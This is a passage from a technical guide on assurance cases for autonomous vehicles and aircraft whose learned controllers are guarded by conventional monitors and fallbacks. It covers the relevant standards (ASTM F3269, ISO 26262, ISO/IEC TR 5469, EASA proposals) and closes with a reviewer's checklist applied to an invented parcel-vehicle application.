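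A health guard checks whether the learned part is working stably. One method makes many small changes to an input, mostly to the features with the greatest effect on the answer, and counts how often the answer stays the same. The method works with any network, but a network can also give a stable but wrong answer to an unfamiliar image. Acceptance therefore requires evidence that stable answers are usually correct, which depends on the network.

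A behaviour guard, such as the braking monitor, checks inputs and outputs against stated limits. The evidence for the braking monitor is its proof, specification and tests, none of which depends on how the controller chooses its commands. Useful limits are much harder to state for perception. A behaviour guard may not detect that a network keeps switching between "bicycle" and "pedestrian", because both labels are allowed.

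Bloomfield and colleagues do not further develop the claim that the fallback returns the system to safety, because they assume the fallback is conventional software, for which established methods can supply the evidence. That assumption is reasonable for a vehicle that only brakes but too generous for one that chooses between stopping and pulling over, as the Cruise crash showed.

**The parts work together.** This is the side claim, and most of the difficulty lies in supporting it. Engineers have to show that the monitor and the learned part do not fail together, which could happen if they share a data stream or if the same situations are hard for both. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, from the earlier TIGARS project, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend that engineers never assume failures are independent and that they base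 their estimates of correlation on experiments where possible. The side claim depends on the learned part even if the monitor contains no machine learning, because retraining the controller can change the demands on the monitor.

Guards that are too sensitive are also a defeater, as is a test programme that covers only part of the permitted region. If nobody has tested the parcel vehicle in snow, the engineers can either run those tests or claim safety only above freezing and add a thermometer check that keeps the vehicle in the depot on cold days. Limiting the claim this way makes it weaker but much better supported.

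The case also has to stay true after approval. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend checking lesser claims during operation, which can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. If a car is supposed to keep one metre away from pedestrians, frequent violations by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest that the design or the assurance case is wrong. Engineers call these measures safety performance indicators.

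### What standards and regulators allow

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) gives the clearest permission for an aircraft to use a function that has not gone through accepted design assurance, provided that assured components limit its effects. These components are the monitor, the fallback, the switch between controllers and an input manager that checks incoming data. Each must reach the level of assurance that the safety assessment of the whole aircraft requires. The standard, which ASTM lists as active, was written mainly for unmanned aircraft and explicitly covers machine learning.

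The designer has to compute where the protection works. If $D_{R_i}$ is the set of conditions in which fallback $i$ provably keeps the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ the set in which monitor $j$ provably detects misbehaviour, the coverage is

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

The system may operate only inside this set. A reviewer should apply the formula separately to each harm. Otherwise, a battery monitor and a braking fallback that both work everywhere would seem to cover every street, although neither detects pedestrians.

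ASTM recommends partitioning the components to keep them independent, but does not require it. It does require the monitor and fallback to use only assured data, so the input manager must check everything that comes from an unassured source. These checks can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, but they may not catch a rangefinder that consistently reads 10 metres too much unless another sensor contradicts it. A designer could therefore follow these rules and still leave a shared sensor fault that only the wider safety assessment would find.

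ASTM also says that designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, but it lists easier updates to the unassured function after certification as a benefit. The results of Terrosi and colleagues showed that the monitor still needs new tests after each update to a learned controller. Even if designers follow the standard, the aviation authority still has to accept the result.

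European rules are less settled. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), including systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). A separate draft concept paper from EASA adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, which would probably include an aircraft controller that acts without human oversight.

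SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate analysis of the gaps concerning reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027, so the main standard may leave important questions open for controllers trained that way.

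For each project, the applicant has to agree with the authority whether an unverified controller may be put behind a verified monitor and how independent the two must be, because neither a proposal nor a draft can settle either point. The US position seems similarly open. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although the work behind it ended in September 2024.

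ISO 26262 is the main standard on faults in the electronic systems of road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, with a lower level, QM, for parts that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two components, for example by assigning D to one and QM to the other. A learned controller can therefore be a QM component if the monitor and fallback meet ASIL D. The two components must be sufficiently independent, so engineers must analyse failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one component to the other. A camera that both components need would undermine their independence.

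ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A network that runs exactly as built but does not recognise a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses harm from such limitations, so dividing the ASIL correctly is only part of the case for accepting a vehicle with learned perception.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functional safety across industries. It distinguishes three groups: AI that performs a safety function, AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it, and AI that is separated well enough to rule out such an effect. The parcel vehicle's controller belongs in the second group, because its mistakes create demands on the monitor. The report describes using conventional supervision to keep an AI system within safe limits, so a monitored design fits its approach. But as a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements,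 including on independence. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. An applicant should confirm the successor's publication status and exact wording before relying on it.

### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

These rules reflect a disagreement about where confidence should come from. Bloomfield and Rushby defend what they call the dependability perspective, which puts as little trust as possible in learned parts and guards them with simpler ones. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which relies on careful training, analysis and testing to assure the learned part itself. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the same contrast as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI".

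The best argument for guarding is that testing alone cannot show that failures are very rare. Engineers can claim a failure rate of one in a billion only if they also understand why the system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. A braking monitor is simple enough to understand, and that understanding also makes later tests more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, $n$ hours without a failure make another $10n$ failure-free hours likely. About 10,000 hours of testing without a failure would then be enough to support a first year with 100,000 hours of operation, and experience from that year could support the next. Koopman objects to extending approval this way from tests and experience alone, but accepts it if there is good prior confidence. Early users still face a higher estimated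 risk than later ones.

Methods for assuring networks directly often don't prove what a case for acceptance needs. A common kind of proof shows that small changes to a particular image do not alter the network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this does not show that the whole system is robust. The network's original answer may have been wrong, and the proof applies only near the images that engineers have checked.

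The best argument for assuring the learned part is that simple guards protect against too few dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite American tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a study that sorted human-driver accidents into 37 categories. If the monitor needs learned perception to recognise the other dangers, engineers still have to assure the network inside the monitor.

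Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, writing that it is difficult to build guards for many systems without using AI to perceive the surroundings. They conclude that both perspectives are needed. In their 2025 position paper, they likewise accept that "the guard itself may use AI". They also invite others to make the case for the trustworthy end of the spectrum, which matters because they are critics of it themselves.

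They compare seven arrangements. In each, the controller uses learned perception to build a model of its surroundings.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| No monitor | No |
| Conventional monitor with its own simple sensing | Yes, if it covers the relevant harms and its interventions are acceptable |
| Monitor that uses the controller's learned perception | No |
| Both of these monitors | Yes, because of the conventional one; the other reduces demands on it |
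| Monitor with separate learned perception | No |
| Several learned perception systems that feed one shared model | Weakly |
| The same, with a conventional monitor added | Yes, with some assurance that demands on the conventional monitor are rare |

The sixth row deserves some scepticism. Combining several perception systems corrects errors that only one of them makes, but the controller and the monitor then share every error that remains. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. If instead half of each sensor's misses come from objects that none of the five recognises, the majority vote detects only about 95%. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help.

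For approval today, the dependability view is the better starting point, because reviewers can check claims about a simple monitor with established methods. How much a simple monitor can cover depends on the job. A drone confined to a block of airspace needs only a conventional navigation system to detect that it is leaving. A shuttle bus on its own track can avoid the hardest perception problems it would meet in traffic. Operators can often make a system acceptable by simplifying the job, even if they cannot improve the network. Where they cannot simplify the job, the case for acceptance must include evidence about learned perception, and the reviewer should accept only the modest claims that this evidence supports.

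### A procedure for the reviewer

The questions below start with the statement of harm and end with the period after approval. The second column lists answers, any one of which should stop approval until the applicant corrects it. The third column applies the questions to an invented application to run 50 parcel vehicles on residential streets at up to 15 km/h, with no staff nearby. The learned controller completes 70% of its trips.

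| Question | Stop approval if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which harms must the system prevent? | The list omits a harm found in the hazard analysis, including harm from a service that fails to arrive. | Collisions, leaving the road and blocking emergency vehicles. No medicines on board. Pass. |
| 2. Where may it operate, and what keeps it there? | Nothing enforces the limits, or only the learned controller does. | Mapped streets above freezing, enforced by conventional navigation and a thermometer. Pass. |
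| 3. Can the monitor detect each harm if the controller's perception fails? | One fault can blind both, and the case does not count it. | A separate laser scanner, for which the vehicle stops whatever the object is. Pass. |
| 4. Does the safe set allow for the worst errors, delays and braking? | The margins rest on typical values. | The vehicle needs 4.3 metres in the worst case and brakes at 4.5. It slows down beside parked vans. Pass. |
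| 5. Is the fallback safe wherever it may act? | Stopping is dangerous somewhere on the route, and there is no other fallback. | One route includes a level crossing. **Stop.** |
| 6. Do the tests match the demands that the current controller creates? | They used an older version or randomly chosen situations. | 3,000 staged demands, with the mix taken from the current version's driving, and no failures. Pass. |
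| 7. Is the remaining risk below the agreed limit? | The upper estimate exceeds the limit, or leaves out hardware and shared failures. | Estimate of $10^{-5}$ harmful events per hour before hardware faults, against a limit of $10^{-7}$. **Stop.** |
| 8. What reopens the case after approval? | The operator can retrain the controller or change the routes without a review. | A review after every such change, and after repeated near misses. Pass. |

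The operator can correct the fifth answer by removing the level crossing from the permitted map. The seventh is more serious because, with one demand per 100 hours and one monitor failure per 1,000 demands, the estimated risk is at least a hundred times too high. The operator could try to prove that a better monitor is reliable enough, but that would take about 300,000 staged demands without a failure, ten times as many as Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible.

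The reviewer should refuse unsupervised operation because the vehicles make dangerous mistakes too often, not because they complete only 70% of deliveries. Raising that rate to 95% through better route-finding would not change the verdict. The operator has to make dangerous mistakes about a hundred times rarer, without shifting the remaining ones towards situations that the monitor handles badly, and then repeat the tests. In the meantime, the reviewer could consider a small trial with an attendant beside each vehicle who can stop it at once. That trial would need its own case for acceptance, including evidence that the attendants stay alert, and its record would count towards unsupervised operation only if the operator logged every time an attendant stepped in.
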